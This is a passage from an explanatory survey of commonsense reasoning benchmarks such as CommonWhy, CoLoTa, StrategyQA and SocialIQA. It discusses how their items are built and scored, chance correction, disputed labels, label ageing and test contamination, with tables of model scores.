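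Many tests of abduction supply the explanations, and the task is to choose the better one. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), 120 people chose between two explanations of how a short story got from its beginning to its end. Writing an explanation is much harder for models. In *AbductionBench*, Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) tested models on 27 datasets, two of them in both forms. On ART, a set of story items, average accuracy was 84.5% when models chose an explanation and 38.2% when they wrote one. On e-CARE, which concerns everyday causes, the figures were 82.8% and 47.5%.

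Some of that drop probably comes from the scoring. In one ART item, a man's wife has a public holiday, and the couple later spend the evening relaxing on the couch. The correct option is that they went cycling at the lake. A model that doesn't see the options might write that they cleared out the garage, which explains the evening equally well but doesn't match the reference answer. Toroghi and colleagues try to avoid this problem by listing several valid causes for each question.

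An earlier dataset, *WikiWhy*, has over 9,000 why-questions based on facts in Wikipedia. Each question comes with a set of statements connecting it to its answer. CommonWhy's questions come from general rules instead, so the same reasoning can be tested on many different entities.

### How the questions are made

The team divided the work between a language model, a database and people:

1. They took commonsense rules from StrategyQA, CREAK and CoLoTa and used them as examples to prompt GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, for more rules.
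2. Two people checked the new rules, and the team kept only those that both accepted.
3. Each rule became a template for a question and its answer, such as "Why wouldn't Person A require a visa to attend event B?"
4. Queries to Wikidata found entities that met all of a rule's conditions. For the visa template, a query looks for a person, an event and two countries with the right citizenship, location and entry rules. The team also kept the triples that support the answer.
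5. They reworded the filled templates as natural questions, because earlier research had found that models do worse on natural wording than on the stiff wording common in such datasets.
6. Two annotators independently read the triples for each question and listed every plausible cause. The team kept the causes that both had found.

The last step is necessary because the valid causes depend on the entity. Visa-free entry for Germans is a valid cause for any German at the match, but British citizenship applies to Barley and not to most other Germans.

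Crowd workers wrote varied items for StrategyQA and CREAK, but the work was slow, and the items depended on what the workers knew and liked to write about. A database query can return obscure politicians as easily as famous ones, and its results can fill the same template thousands of times. CommonWhy has more than five times as many questions as StrategyQA, and each comes with the exact facts needed to answer it.

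The method also has drawbacks. Questions from the same template all test the same rule, so 15,000 questions test far fewer than 15,000 rules. A mistake in a template can also produce many bad questions, whereas a crowd worker's mistake usually spoils only one. For example, if a query for the visa template ignored dates, it could return someone who died decades before the match.

CommonWhy may also contain patterns typical of GPT-5.1 in place of those typical of crowd workers. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had language models write new versions of two crowdsourced reading-comprehension datasets. The new items were often valid and cost much less, but they were easier for models than the originals. However, *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.74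 between models' accuracies on model-written and human-written questions, so the two kinds of question measure much the same thing. Both findings apply only partly to CommonWhy, where the model supplied rules and the facts came from Wikidata. GPT-5.1 is also one of the models the team tested, and it may do unusually well on rules it wrote itself.

### Scoring by a model judge

As with ATOMIC, free-text answers need a judge. Toroghi and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, instead of people. An answer counts as correct if GPT-4o rates it as logically equivalent to at least one of the listed causes.

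The team split the questions in half by the number of Wikidata triples about their entities. The table gives the share of correct answers in each half. For the rare half, whose entities have fewer triples, it also gives ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap.

| System | Correct, rare entities | Correct, common entities | ROUGE-L, rare entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 67.9% | 68.5% | 0.258 |
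| GPT-5.1 | 57.1% | 60.5% | 0.223 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.8% | 46.2% | 0.318 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.9% | 41.6% | 0.188 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.2% | 43.4% | 0.257 |
| KGR (GPT-5.1 with Wikidata) | 56.2% | 62.3% | 0.230 |
| KB-Binder (GPT-5.1 with Wikidata) | 18.5% | 20.5% | 0.099 |

The best model, o3, was trained to reason at length before answering, but so was DeepSeek-V3.2, which did much worse. The results include no human score, so it is unclear how 68% compares with what a careful person with access to Wikidata would achieve.

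Looking up facts in Wikidata helped little. KB-Binder translates each question into a database query, which works poorly because no triple in Wikidata states why Barley needs no visa. KGR has GPT-5.1 draft an answer and then corrects its claims against Wikidata, but it scored about the same as GPT-5.1 alone. On CoLoTa, however, access to Wikidata removed most of the wrong answers in Klein and Ohnemus's tests. One possible reason for the difference is that GPT-4o checks only whether an answer matches a listed cause, so correcting a false detail elsewhere makes the answer more accurate but doesn't raise its score.

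### Why word overlap ranks the models differently

Gemini 2.5 Flash has the highest ROUGE-L score in the table, although o3 gave correct answers far more often. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the answer and in a listed cause. Like the BLEU scores used for ATOMIC, it can rate a wrong answer above a right one because the wrong answer shares more words with the reference.

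Length matters as well. Suppose the listed cause is "She holds UK citizenship". If a model writes it word for word within a 40-word answer, all four words of the cause are matched, but only a tenth of the answer's words are. ROUGE-L is usually the harmonic mean of these two shares:

2 × 1 × 0.1 / (1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.18

This complete and correct explanation scores far below the wrong answer "She holds US citizenship", which gets 0.75.

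BERTScore results suggest that length did affect the ranking. BERTScore uses a language model to compare the meanings of words. Its recall measures how much of the listed cause the answer covers, and its precision measures how much of the answer matches the cause. On rare entities, Gemini and GPT-5.1 had similar recall, at 0.48 and 0.42, but Gemini's precision was 0.28 and GPT-5.1's was 0.07, probably because GPT-5.1 wrote much more that was not in the listed cause. Gemini also led on BERTScore overall, so comparing meanings instead of exact words did not solve the problem. Toroghi and colleagues conclude that a model judge is necessary.

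### Why is the gap between rare and common entities so small?

The five language models scored 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points lower on rare entities. If the team tested all 15,000 questions, the margin of error for such a difference is about 1.5 points, so the gaps for o3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 could be due to chance. In *CoLoTa*, accuracy fell by 15 to 42 points when obscure entities replaced famous ones.

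CommonWhy's question format should have made its gap larger than that of a yes/no benchmark. If a model knows the answer to a share k of yes/no questions and guesses the rest, it scores k + (1 − k)/2. A 20-point loss of knowledge then lowers its score by only 10 points, because half of the new guesses are right. A model can rarely guess the answer to a why-question, so the same loss would lower its score by nearly 20 points.

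Part of the explanation is that CommonWhy makes a fairer comparison. Both halves of the dataset use the same rules, whereas CoLoTa's paired items often differed in more than how well known the entity was.

The way the team divided the questions probably matters too. They cut a single collection into equal halves, so many entities fall just above or just below the dividing line and are about equally well known. CoLoTa instead replaces famous entities with obscure ones. Some of the facts in a question may also be familiar even when its subject is obscure. For example, the visa template always involves two countries, and models contain a lot of information about countries.

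The use of newer models can't be the main reason for the smaller gap on CommonWhy, because Llama 3.3 70B was tested on both datasets. Its score fell 42 points on CoLoTa's claims, partly because it gave no verdict on some of them, and only 4 points on CommonWhy. Newer models may still have learned more about obscure entities, which would fit o3's very small gap.

Lenient judging could also hide a gap, but only if the judge is more lenient about rare entities. Let c be the true share of correct answers, m the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then:

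measured score = c(1 − m) + (1 − c)f

measured gap = true gap × (1 − m − f)

If m and f are each 10% for both rare and common entities, a true gap of 20 points appears as 16. Mistakes spread evenly over the two halves would have to be extremely common to shrink that gap to 2 points.

Uneven leniency is more plausible because a why-question contains clues to its answer. A model asked why someone doesn't need a visa can reply that they must come from a country whose citizens don't need one, even if it has no information about that person. The person's name may even suggest which country. If GPT-4o accepts such answers, a model can score well on questions about obscure people with almost no information about them.

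The factuality scores are consistent with this. Toroghi and colleagues calculated FActScores, as they had for CoLoTa, for the answers GPT-4o judged correct. The scores were modest for every model, and lower for rare entities. GPT-4o therefore often accepted answers that gave the right cause but got facts about the entity wrong, especially when the entity was obscure.

The small gap is probably due mainly to the equal split and the information in the questions, so it is not good evidence that models handle obscure entities nearly as well as famous ones. The published results can't show how much each factor contributes. Asking about the same entities and rules in yes/no form would help separate the two effects.

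### Valid causes that are not on the list

If a model gives a valid cause that is missing from the list, its answer counts as an error. Keeping only the causes that both annotators found makes the list reliable but less complete. Suppose each annotator notices a particular valid cause 80% of the time, independently of the other:

both notice it: 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%

at least one notices it: 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96%

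The team's rule would omit 36% of the valid causes from the list, while including every cause that either annotator found would omit 4%. The longer list would contain more mistakes, but a third person could have checked the causes that only one annotator found.

The annotators also worked only from the triples that the team had retrieved. A model could therefore be marked wrong for giving a true and sufficient reason that appears in a newspaper article but not in Wikidata. This is more likely with famous people, so it could lower scores on common entities and make the gap look smaller. However, famous people tend to have more triples, which gives annotators more causes to list and models more ways to be right.

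Some of the 32% of o3's answers that were marked wrong are therefore probably valid explanations. People could estimate how many by reading a sample of them.

### How hard is CommonWhy now?

The original tests used models from 2024 and 2025. In November 2026, Salimi and colleagues tested eight models on CommonWhy, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the average score was about 48%. They had excluded datasets that current models had already mastered from their tests.

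That average cannot be compared directly with o3's 68%. Four of the eight models were small ones that the team ran on its own machines, and none was its developer's strongest at the time. The team used only 50 of the questions, so a single model's score has a margin of error of up to about 14 points.

Salimi and colleagues also used a different judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and told it to reject any answer that hedged or named a different cause from the reference. Their instructions refer to a single reference explanation, while CommonWhy often has several. If the judge was given only one, it would have rejected some answers that GPT-4o would have accepted. The team read samples of the judge's decisions but did not systematically measure its accuracy.

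CommonWhy was therefore still difficult for small and mid-sized models in late 2026. The strongest models may do much better, but they could not reach 100% if the list omits some of their valid explanations.

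## The eight datasets side by side

The four entity-based datasets are closely related. CREAK reused StrategyQA's list of Wikipedia pages, CoLoTa rewrote items from both, and CommonWhy took rules from all three. The concept-based datasets are less closely related, although SocialIQA used events from ATOMIC. The table lists the concept-based datasets first.

| Dataset | Seed | Who writes the item | Right answer | Wrong answers | Filter | Format | Knowledge needed |
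|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Linked ConceptNet concepts | Crowd worker | A concept set in advance | Three from ConceptNet, one from the writer | One of two checkers must agree | Five options | Everyday, mostly spatial |
| ATOMIC | Event phrase from text | Crowd workers | Workers' free answers | None | Removal of unreliable workers | Free text | Everyday events and motives |
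| SocialIQA | ATOMIC event | Crowd workers | Writer's answer, confirmed by vote | Writer's own, or right answers to another question | Majority vote, style classifier | Three options | Social |
| PIQA | Instructables page | Crowd worker | Writer's solution | Writer's altered solution | Checkers' agreement, AFLite | Two options | Physical |
| StrategyQA | Wikipedia title | Crowd worker | Yes or no, set in advance | The opposite answer | Eight RoBERTa models | Yes/no | Facts plus common sense |
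| CREAK | Choice of five Wikipedia titles | Crowd worker | Writer's intended label | The opposite answer | Researchers read development and test claims | True/false | Facts plus common sense |
| CoLoTa | Older item and an obscure entity | Research team | Wikidata facts plus a written rule | The opposite answer | Two annotators check that Wikidata has the facts | Yes/no or true/false | Obscure facts plus common sense |
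| CommonWhy | Rule, mostly from GPT-5.1 | Template filled from Wikidata | Causes that two annotators both found | None | Two people must accept each rule | Free text | Facts plus common sense |

Only the seed and knowledge-needed columns consistently separate the concept-based datasets from the entity-based ones. The entity-based seeds all trace back to Wikipedia or Wikidata. The other columns show overlap between the two families. For example, each family has one dataset with free-text answers and at least one that used models as a filter.

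Concept-based and entity-based benchmarks also differ in how people can settle a dispute about a label. The only evidence that "hen house" is the wrong answer to the fox question is what other people would choose, whereas anyone unsure whether Aristotle used a laptop can look up when he lived and when laptops were invented. But records settle only the factual part of an item, and Wikidata doesn't show whether sending a messenger counts as speaking to someone 100 miles away.

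Yes/no and true/false items need no distractors, which are among the hardest parts of an item to write. This format also changes where artifacts can occur. In SocialIQA, a harsh tone can reveal that an option is wrong, while in CREAK the clue has to be in the claim itself, such as the word "only".

Filtering for difficulty doesn't require a model either. *CoLoTa* gave priority to StrategyQA questions with more steps and CREAK claims with longer explanations, so it favors the more complicated items from both sources even before the entities are changed.

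### One rule in eight formats

The Aristotle question relies on the rule that people can use only things that exist during their lifetime. The made-up test items below apply this rule mostly to Mozart, who died in 1791, and to recorded sound, which nobody could play back until Thomas Edison's phonograph of 1877.

- StrategyQA (invented): "Did Mozart ever hear a recording of his own music?" The label is "no". The steps are to find when Mozart died, find when people could first play back sound, and compare the dates.
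- CREAK (invented): "Mozart listened to recordings of his operas while he worked" is false. The same worker might write the true claim "Mozart heard his operas in live performances."
- CoLoTa (invented): "Could Maria de Ventadorn have heard a recording of her own poems?" The label is "no" for the same reason, but the model has to know when a much more obscure person lived.
- CommonWhy (invented): "Why couldn't Mozart have heard a recording of his own music?" The listed cause is that he died decades before anyone could play one.

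Some real items require the same rule. CREAK's contrast set includes the false claim that the Beatles released their first album on Spotify. One CoLoTa question is whether Giovanni Battista Crespi, an Italian painter who died in 1632, could have read *L'apostolo popolare*.

Toroghi and colleagues give a related example from CommonWhy, a question about why the North Korean gymnast An Chang-ok couldn't have voted for Choi Kyu-hah to become president of South Korea. The three listed causes are that Choi took office in 1979 and An was born in 2003, that she is not a South Korean citizen, and that Choi did not come to power through a public election.

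The rule also works in CommonsenseQA if the question supplies the period. Suppose a worker sees the concept "music" with three places where people hear it: "concert hall", "elevator" and "car". For "concert hall", the worker could write "Where did people go to hear music before anyone could record it?" The extra distractors might be "record shop" and "headphones".

In SocialIQA, the rule has to give someone a reason to act. In an invented item, Robin walks on stage in a play set in the 1700s and notices she is still wearing a digital watch. The question is what Robin will want to do next. The correct answer is "hide the watch", and the wrong answers are "show the audience the time" and "get into costume". "Get into costume" is a question-switched answer because it describes what Robin needed to do beforehand.

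Both of these items state the period in their text, while for the entity-based items the reader has to remember or look up the dates.

The rule fits PIQA's format but not its subject, which is physical commonsense. For example, an invented item might give the goal of making a stage set look like a room from the 1700s and offer two solutions, putting a candle on the table or putting a flashlight there. Both objects would light the room, and no physical property makes the candle the better choice, so the item would test knowledge of history.

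ATOMIC cannot express the rule well, because PersonX has no dates and the nine relations don't cover things that cannot happen. In the closest triple, someone would need to invent the record player before PersonX plays a record. This is true, but few workers would think to write it. The HinderedBy relation in ATOMIC 2020 works better, as in the made-up example (PersonX plays a record, HinderedBy, PersonX lives in the 1700s).

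### Items that fit the other family

The division between concept-based and entity-based benchmarks fits whole datasets better than individual questions. Talmor and colleagues found that some CommonsenseQA questions require factual knowledge, and a few answer labels name specific places, such as "west texas" for a question about a lizard and "iowa" for one about pork chops.

StrategyQA and CREAK are mostly about entities, but both include some items about general concepts. Geva and colleagues' examples from StrategyQA include "Can one spot helium?" and a question about whether it is normal to find parsley in several sections of a grocery store. CREAK includes the claim "All nuns act in holy ways", and about a fifth of its seed entities are common nouns or abstract ideas.

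The CoLoTa team found the claim about nuns vague and noted that it concerns no particular entity. Their version says that Léocadie Gascoin, a French nun, considered her job to be holy. They made a similar change to a claim about an unnamed civil engineer who designed a city's new suspension bridge.

A simple replacement test can show which family an item belongs to:

1. Replace each name with a plain description of the kind of thing it refers to.
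2. Show the new version to several people who may not look anything up, and let them answer "can't tell".
3. If most of them still reach the label, the item is concept-based. If most can't tell, it is entity-based.

The table applies the test to some real items. The last column is an estimate of what most readers would say.

| Original | After replacement | Can readers still answer? |
|---|---|---|
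| Kai buys a product from Amazon and will want to wait for the package | Kai buys it from an online shop | Yes |
| A fox is unwelcome in a "hen house", with "england" as a distractor | The distractor is "a country" | Yes |
| Someone buying pork chops at a corner shop may be in "iowa", with "town" as a distractor | The label is "a US state" | No |
| Are more watermelons grown in Texas than in Antarctica? | In a US state than on a continent? | No |
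| Did Aristotle use a laptop? | Did a philosopher use a laptop? | No |

The test checks whether an item depends on facts about a particular thing, however well known those facts are. The watermelon question fails because it depends on what Antarctica is like, even though nearly everyone knows that.

The result depends on how the entity is described. "Did an ancient Greek philosopher use a laptop?" is easy to answer because the description reveals the period, which the reader is supposed to supply. A description should therefore leave out the fact that the item tests. One neutral source is Wikidata's "instance of" property, which Geva and colleagues used to sort StrategyQA's subjects into categories. But the property is coarse, and lists both Aristotle and Léocadie Gascoin as "human". Readers can't tell from that whether Gascoin considered her job holy, but they can make a good guess if they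 know she was a nun, so her occupation is the only fact about her that the item needs.

When a panel of readers takes the test, the result is the percentage who can still answer the item. The lower the percentage, the more the item depends on the name.

Onoe and colleagues did something similar when they retrained a model on CREAK's claims with the names removed. But their result applies to the dataset as a whole, and a retrained model can also use word patterns. Replacing the names keeps the sentences readable, and people who have not trained on the dataset are less likely to pick up its artifacts.

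The helium question contains no entity name to replace, because helium is a kind of substance. Still, a reader who knows only that helium is a gas can't be sure of the answer, since some gases have a color. Answering it requires a fact that people learn at school, even though it is about a general kind of thing.

### General knowledge that people have to learn

The helium question raises a second distinction, which Do and colleagues draw between common sense and referenced knowledge. They count "Mountains are high" as common sense and the exact height of Mount Fuji as referenced knowledge. The dictionary definition of a mountain is also referenced knowledge, even though it names no particular mountain.

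Three postgraduate researchers who had worked on common sense classified 100 random development items from CommonsenseQA and CommonsenseQA 2.0. A week later, they judged the same items on eight features, such as whether people usually learn the knowledge from their own experience. They classified the items first so that the features would not determine the classification.

By majority vote, 27% of the CommonsenseQA items were judged to need referenced knowledge, about half the share in CommonsenseQA 2.0. The margin of error is nine percentage points. Both datasets are concept-based, so an item can be about general concepts without testing common sense.

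One of the eight features was whether the knowledge concerns a specific, named thing. It was not among the strongest predictors of referenced knowledge in either dataset. This may be partly because the datasets contain few names, but referenced knowledge can also be general, such as the fact that male seahorses give birth. A simple decision tree based on the features was tested on 20 of the 100 items from each dataset. It matched the researchers' classification for 19 of the CommonsenseQA items (95%) and 17 of the CommonsenseQA 2.0 items (85%).

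Do and colleagues also enlarged the samples to 300 items per dataset and tested four models from 2023. These results are now history:

| Model | CommonsenseQA: common sense | CommonsenseQA: referenced | CommonsenseQA 2.0: common sense | CommonsenseQA 2.0: referenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 75.5% | 80.6% | 70.9% | 74.7% |
| ChatGPT | 75.1% | 76.1% | 66.4% | 64.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 61.4% | 68.7% | 43.6% | 47.4% |
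| Mixtral 8x7B | 72.1% | 79.1% | 60.9% | 67.9% |

All the models except ChatGPT scored 4 to 7 points lower on the commonsense items, and Do and colleagues conclude that common sense was harder for them than recalling facts. The evidence is weak because each difference has a margin of error of about 11 points. That estimate assumes groups of 233 and 67 items for CommonsenseQA and 110 and 190 for CommonsenseQA 2.0, which fit the percentages. The models also answered the same items, so one unusually hard group could have lowered all their scores.

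Not everyone would classify the items this way. Do and colleagues' survey of earlier definitions includes an example of common sense from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research: "London is in the south of England". Another, from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, is that nobody can walk from Central Park to the Golden Gate Bridge in fifteen minutes, which is very similar to CREAK's claim about driving from La Jolla to New York. Davis thinks the boundaries between types of knowledge are so vague that "it would be wasted effort to try to make them precise".

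Annotators agreed fairly well on the distinction, but Do and colleagues acknowledge that it remains partly subjective. They classified the knowledge each item requires rather than the reasoning, so an item that needs a learned fact may still take common sense to answer.

### How labels age

A label can become wrong even if the item doesn't change. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied five older benchmarks of factual questions, none of which is among the eight here. They selected questions whose answers can change over time and used an automated system to search for the current answers. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the benchmarks' answers to these questions no longer matched those the system found. The share was highest for BoolQ, which was part of the training data for most of StrategyQA's filter models.

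These percentages exclude questions with permanent answers, so they don't apply to whole benchmarks. Some mismatches are search errors. In a manual check, about 10% of the system's answers did not accurately reflect the evidence it had found.

Many entity-based items can't go out of date because they concern past events, such as Aristotle dying before the laptop was invented. Items about living people, companies and laws are more likely to. For example, CREAK's workers wrote in 2021 that many business owners rely on WordPress, which will stop being true if another product replaces WordPress.

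Putting a date in the question helps keep its answer correct when facts change. Toroghi and colleagues give two versions of a question about Katarina Barley's visa. One is about the 2024 Champions League final, so a later change in British entry rules would not affect it. The other asks, with no date, why she wouldn't need a visa to travel to the UK. One of its listed causes is her diplomatic status as a high-ranking official, which she could lose by leaving office.

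General items depend more on culture and technology. In one of Sap and colleagues' examples from ATOMIC, PersonX needs to dial 911 to call the police, which is right in the United States but not in Britain. In a CommonsenseQA question about the reason to pay a television bill, the answer labeled correct is "legal", and "entertaining" is a distractor. That label makes more sense where the law requires a television license than where people pay for a subscription they can cancel.

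People in the same country may not agree on the answers. In *Common to Whom?* (2026), people from five regions of India answered 515 questions about everyday life, and only 39.4% of the questions had the same answer in all five regions. These questions are about culture, so agreement would probably be much higher on questions that depend less on it.

A fact about an entity usually changes at a particular time, such as when an official leaves office, while a cultural label may already be wrong for some readers when the dataset is released. Entity-based items can have this problem too, because their rules may depend on culture. For example, under one CoLoTa rule, it makes sense for a Latin American girl about to turn 15 to ask for a *quinceañera*, a traditional birthday celebration.

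Outdated facts are easier to find than cultural differences. StrategyQA's evidence comes from a 2020 copy of Wikipedia, so researchers can compare it with the current pages. CoLoTa and CommonWhy list the Wikidata triples for each item, so a program could flag those that have changed. Someone would have to research CREAK's claims again. To check a concept-based label, researchers would have to ask people again, preferably in more than one place.

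## What a score on each kind shows

Chance level depends on the number of options, but a simple correction puts scores from different formats on the same scale:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

A model that guesses throughout averages 0, and a perfect model gets 1. In the first tests, BERT-large scored 55.9% on CommonsenseQA, 64.5% on SocialIQA and 66.8% on PIQA, so PIQA looks like the easiest of the three. The correction reverses this:

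CommonsenseQA: (0.559 − 0.2) / 0.8 ≈ 45%

SocialIQA: (0.645 − 0.333) / 0.667 ≈ 47%

PIQA: (0.668 − 0.5) / 0.5 ≈ 34%

The formula assumes that a model can answer a share k of the questions and picks at random on the rest. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k) × chance, and solving for k gives the corrected score. Real models seldom pick at random. BERT-large scored 45.5% on SocialIQA's development set when given only the answer options. Using that figure as the baseline, instead of the 33.3% chance rate, lowers its corrected development score from 49% to 38%.

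The correction applies to both families of benchmark, although CommonWhy's written explanations hardly need it.

### Facts and reasoning on a yes/no item

Suppose a model has the facts for a share f of the items in an entity-based yes/no dataset, reasons correctly on a share r of those, and flips a coin for all the rest. Then:

accuracy = fr + (1 − fr) / 2

If f = 80% and r = 95%, fr is 0.76 and the model scores 88%. If f drops to 40% and r stays the same, fr is 0.38 and the model scores 69%. Its score falls by 19 points even though it reasons equally well in both cases.

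Correcting for chance doesn't help here, because the corrected score is fr, the share of items for which the model has the facts multiplied by the share of those it reasons about correctly. A model with the facts for 95% of the items and correct reasoning on 80% of those would also score 88% before correction.

These numbers are an illustration, and they depend on several assumptions:

- The model has either all the facts that an item needs or none of them.
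- When its reasoning fails, it is still right half the time. If failed reasoning always led to the wrong answer, the two scores would be 86% and 68%.
- It never declines to answer, and nothing in the wording gives away the label.
- It reasons equally well about every entity. The CoLoTa results suggest that this is only roughly true.

Supplying the facts is one way to separate the two factors. In the example, this raises f to 1 and the score to 97.5%, or 95% after correction. Dividing the old corrected score by the new one gives 0.76 / 0.95 = 0.8, the share of items for which the model already had the facts.

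StrategyQA's first results allow a rough version of this calculation. RoBERTa scored 63.6% with only the question and 70.7% with the correct paragraphs, or 27% and 41% after correction for guessing. This implies that it had the facts for at most about two thirds of the questions and reasoned correctly on at least 41% of those. These figures are limits because the paragraphs were sometimes incomplete, and they are approximate because each accuracy has a margin of error of about four points.

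The same arithmetic applies to concept-based items, but their writers intend f to be close to 100%, so a low score should mean that a model lacks common sense. This is less certain for CommonsenseQA, because Do and colleagues judged that about a quarter of its items need knowledge that people get from lessons or reference works.

### Scores of recent models

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested 14 models on four of these datasets without solved examples. Balepur and colleagues later tested ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on up to 1,000 items from each of three of the datasets. The table gives the scores of three of the 14 models when they answered directly, and the average score of the ten later models.

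| Dataset | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B | Average of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 87.3% | 84.3% | 84.4% | 78% |
| SocialIQA | 81.5% | 81.0% | 80.9% | 80% |
| PIQA | 95.5% | 94.5% | 90.6% | 91% |
| StrategyQA | 85.5% | 76.3% | 83.8% | not tested |

After correction, GPT-4o scores 84% on CommonsenseQA, 72% on SocialIQA, 91% on PIQA and 71% on StrategyQA. The 2025 result for CREAK is from GPT-4o-mini, which scores 81%, or 62% after correction.

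The averages in the last column understate what the best of the ten models can do, because the group includes weaker models such as Cohere's Command R. Gemini 2.5 Flash also averaged only 56% over all 12 datasets in the study, below Command R's 70%, perhaps because it often failed to answer in the required format.

Much of the recent research using these datasets is on small or open models. Gevers and Daelemans tested open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and *FLUX* (2026), which describes models with up to 3 billion parameters, includes CommonsenseQA, PIQA and SocialIQA in its evaluation. Chizhov and colleagues note that the related test HellaSwag still appears in technical reports for two open models, Google's Gemma 3 and OLMo 3. Small models still have room to improve on such tests, but leading laboratories have less reason to report PIQA for their strongest models because GPT-4o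 had already reached 95.5% in 2024.

### Saturation when people dispute the labels

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that the differences between their scores no longer show which model is better. The practical maximum is below 100% if some labels are wrong or debatable.

Palta and colleagues measured how often the label differs from the option people find most plausible, using 125 items each from SocialIQA and CommonsenseQA, the two datasets with the most subjective answers. Five people rated each option's plausibility from 1 to 5 without seeing the other options. The highest-rated option differed from the label in 22.4% of the items in each dataset. In one SocialIQA item, Ash retakes a failed test and does better, and the question is how Ash will feel. Raters gave "proud" 4.8, "relieved" 4.2 and "accomplished" 3.6, but "proud" is not the label.

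When Palta and colleagues showed people the whole item, the majority chose the labeled answer in just over 87% of cases on both datasets. A system that always gave the majority's answer would score about 87%, with a margin of error of about six points. GPT-4o already matches this on CommonsenseQA, with 87.3%. A model that scores higher may have learned which answers this dataset's workers preferred, rather than gained more common sense.

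The team also compared models with individual people on the disputed items, where the highest-rated option was not the label, and on the rest.

| | SocialIQA, disputed | SocialIQA, other | CommonsenseQA, disputed | CommonsenseQA, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 53.8% | 89.9% | 59.3% | 92.0% |
| Average of nine models | 53.8% | 84.1% | 63.4% | 82.8% |
| People | 71.2% | 94.4% | 70.4% | 92.6% |

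On CommonsenseQA, GPT-4 scored almost as high as people on the undisputed items, so most of its three-point overall gap came from the disputed ones. People still chose the labeled answer about 70% of the time on those items, far more often than by chance, so the disputed labels are not just noise. The disputed groups are small, with fewer than 30 items each.

Balepur and colleagues had language models check items against 19 rules that educators use for writing exam questions. Most SocialIQA items broke at least two rules, and the ten tested models averaged 79% on those, compared with 97% on the small minority that broke fewer. The gap was 12 points on CommonsenseQA (77% and 89%) and 3 on PIQA (90% and 93%). Better-written items may also be easier for other reasons, but the SocialIQA result suggests that many of the remaining errors come from unclear items.

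They also looked for shortcuts, meaning clues in the options that let a model answer without the question. Three models were given only the options, and each chose an answer and guessed the question. An item counted as having a shortcut if the models chose the correct answer but guessed the wrong question. This excludes cases where a model worked out the question and then answered it. About 23% of SocialIQA's items had shortcuts. When given the full items, though, the models were no more accurate on those with shortcuts than on the others, so the shortcuts probably added little to their scores.

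Disputed labels affect models' scores more than their ranking. Gevers and Daelemans compared 23 models of widely varying sizes on SocialIQA's roughly 2,000 development items and on a filtered version that keeps about 1,300 of them, and the models ranked in much the same order on both. Rankings change more easily when models are closely matched. When Balepur and colleagues removed flawed items from all 12 datasets, some of the ten models moved by up to two places.

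These audits cover concept-based datasets. The StrategyQA team agreed with 94% of the labels it checked in its own dataset, which suggests a somewhat higher maximum score, but the team could look up facts, so its check is not directly comparable to the audits.

### Finding bad labels from models' answers

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found suspect labels without collecting new human judgments. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each item together. Their version gives the probability that a model of ability θ chooses the labeled answer to an item:

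P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 as ability increases, so P moves from c for very weak models towards d for very strong ones. On a difficult but sound item, d is close to 1, because a strong enough model will get it right. If d is close to 0, stronger models are less likely to choose the label, which suggests the label is wrong.

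Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, with d fixed at 1 and then at 0, and ranked the items by how much better the fit was with d at 0. They used 114 models and about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks, none of which is among the eight datasets here. Of the 200 highest-ranked items, 95% were mislabeled according to a check that used GPT-5.4 to combine the judgments of several strong models. This check is not fully independent, because items also rank high when strong models disagree with their labels.

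The method could help with SocialIQA and CommonsenseQA, but it can't distinguish a bad label from a mistake that all strong models make. It also can't resolve questions with two reasonable answers, such as how Ash feels.

A high score can be a warning sign. Land and Bikel found that one model trained to rate other models' answers agreed with 78% of the labels flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for its peers. They suggest that the model had trained on the test items or that its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

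### Do the scores predict anything else?

Gevers and Daelemans tested whether models that do well on SocialIQA, PIQA, HellaSwag and WinoGrande also do well on eight other tasks that need common sense, such as understanding indirect requests or following the order of events in a conversation. A correlation alone could just mean that better models are better at everything, so they controlled for model size and scores on grammar, mathematics and science tests. They then checked whether the commonsense scores improved predictions of performance on the eight tasks for model families left out of the analysis.

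The scores helped most consistently to predict performance on two tasks, inferring what a character with a false belief will think or do and judging whether a sequence of physical events is possible. They predicted sarcasm recognition poorly. SocialIQA was not reliably better than the other tests at predicting performance on social tasks, nor was PIQA at predicting performance on physical ones. A high SocialIQA score is therefore weak evidence of a separate social skill. Some of the eight tasks had as few as 31 items, so the study could have missed weaker relationships. It also did not include any entity-based datasets.

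### Test items in training data

A model that has seen a test item and its label during training can repeat the answer. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which presents a tool for searching very large text collections, reports several ways that test items get into training data: some benchmarks take their items from the web, some later benchmarks and quizzes reuse existing items, and papers and blog posts quote items as examples. The title of the StrategyQA paper, for instance, is one of the dataset's questions.

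Searches of training text have found few copies of concept-based items. *FLUX* reports a search of about 62 million documents for items from nine benchmarks. Of the 517 matching items, eight were from PIQA and one was from SocialIQA. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports six PIQA matches in one large web collection and two in another, based on samples of up to a million documents each.

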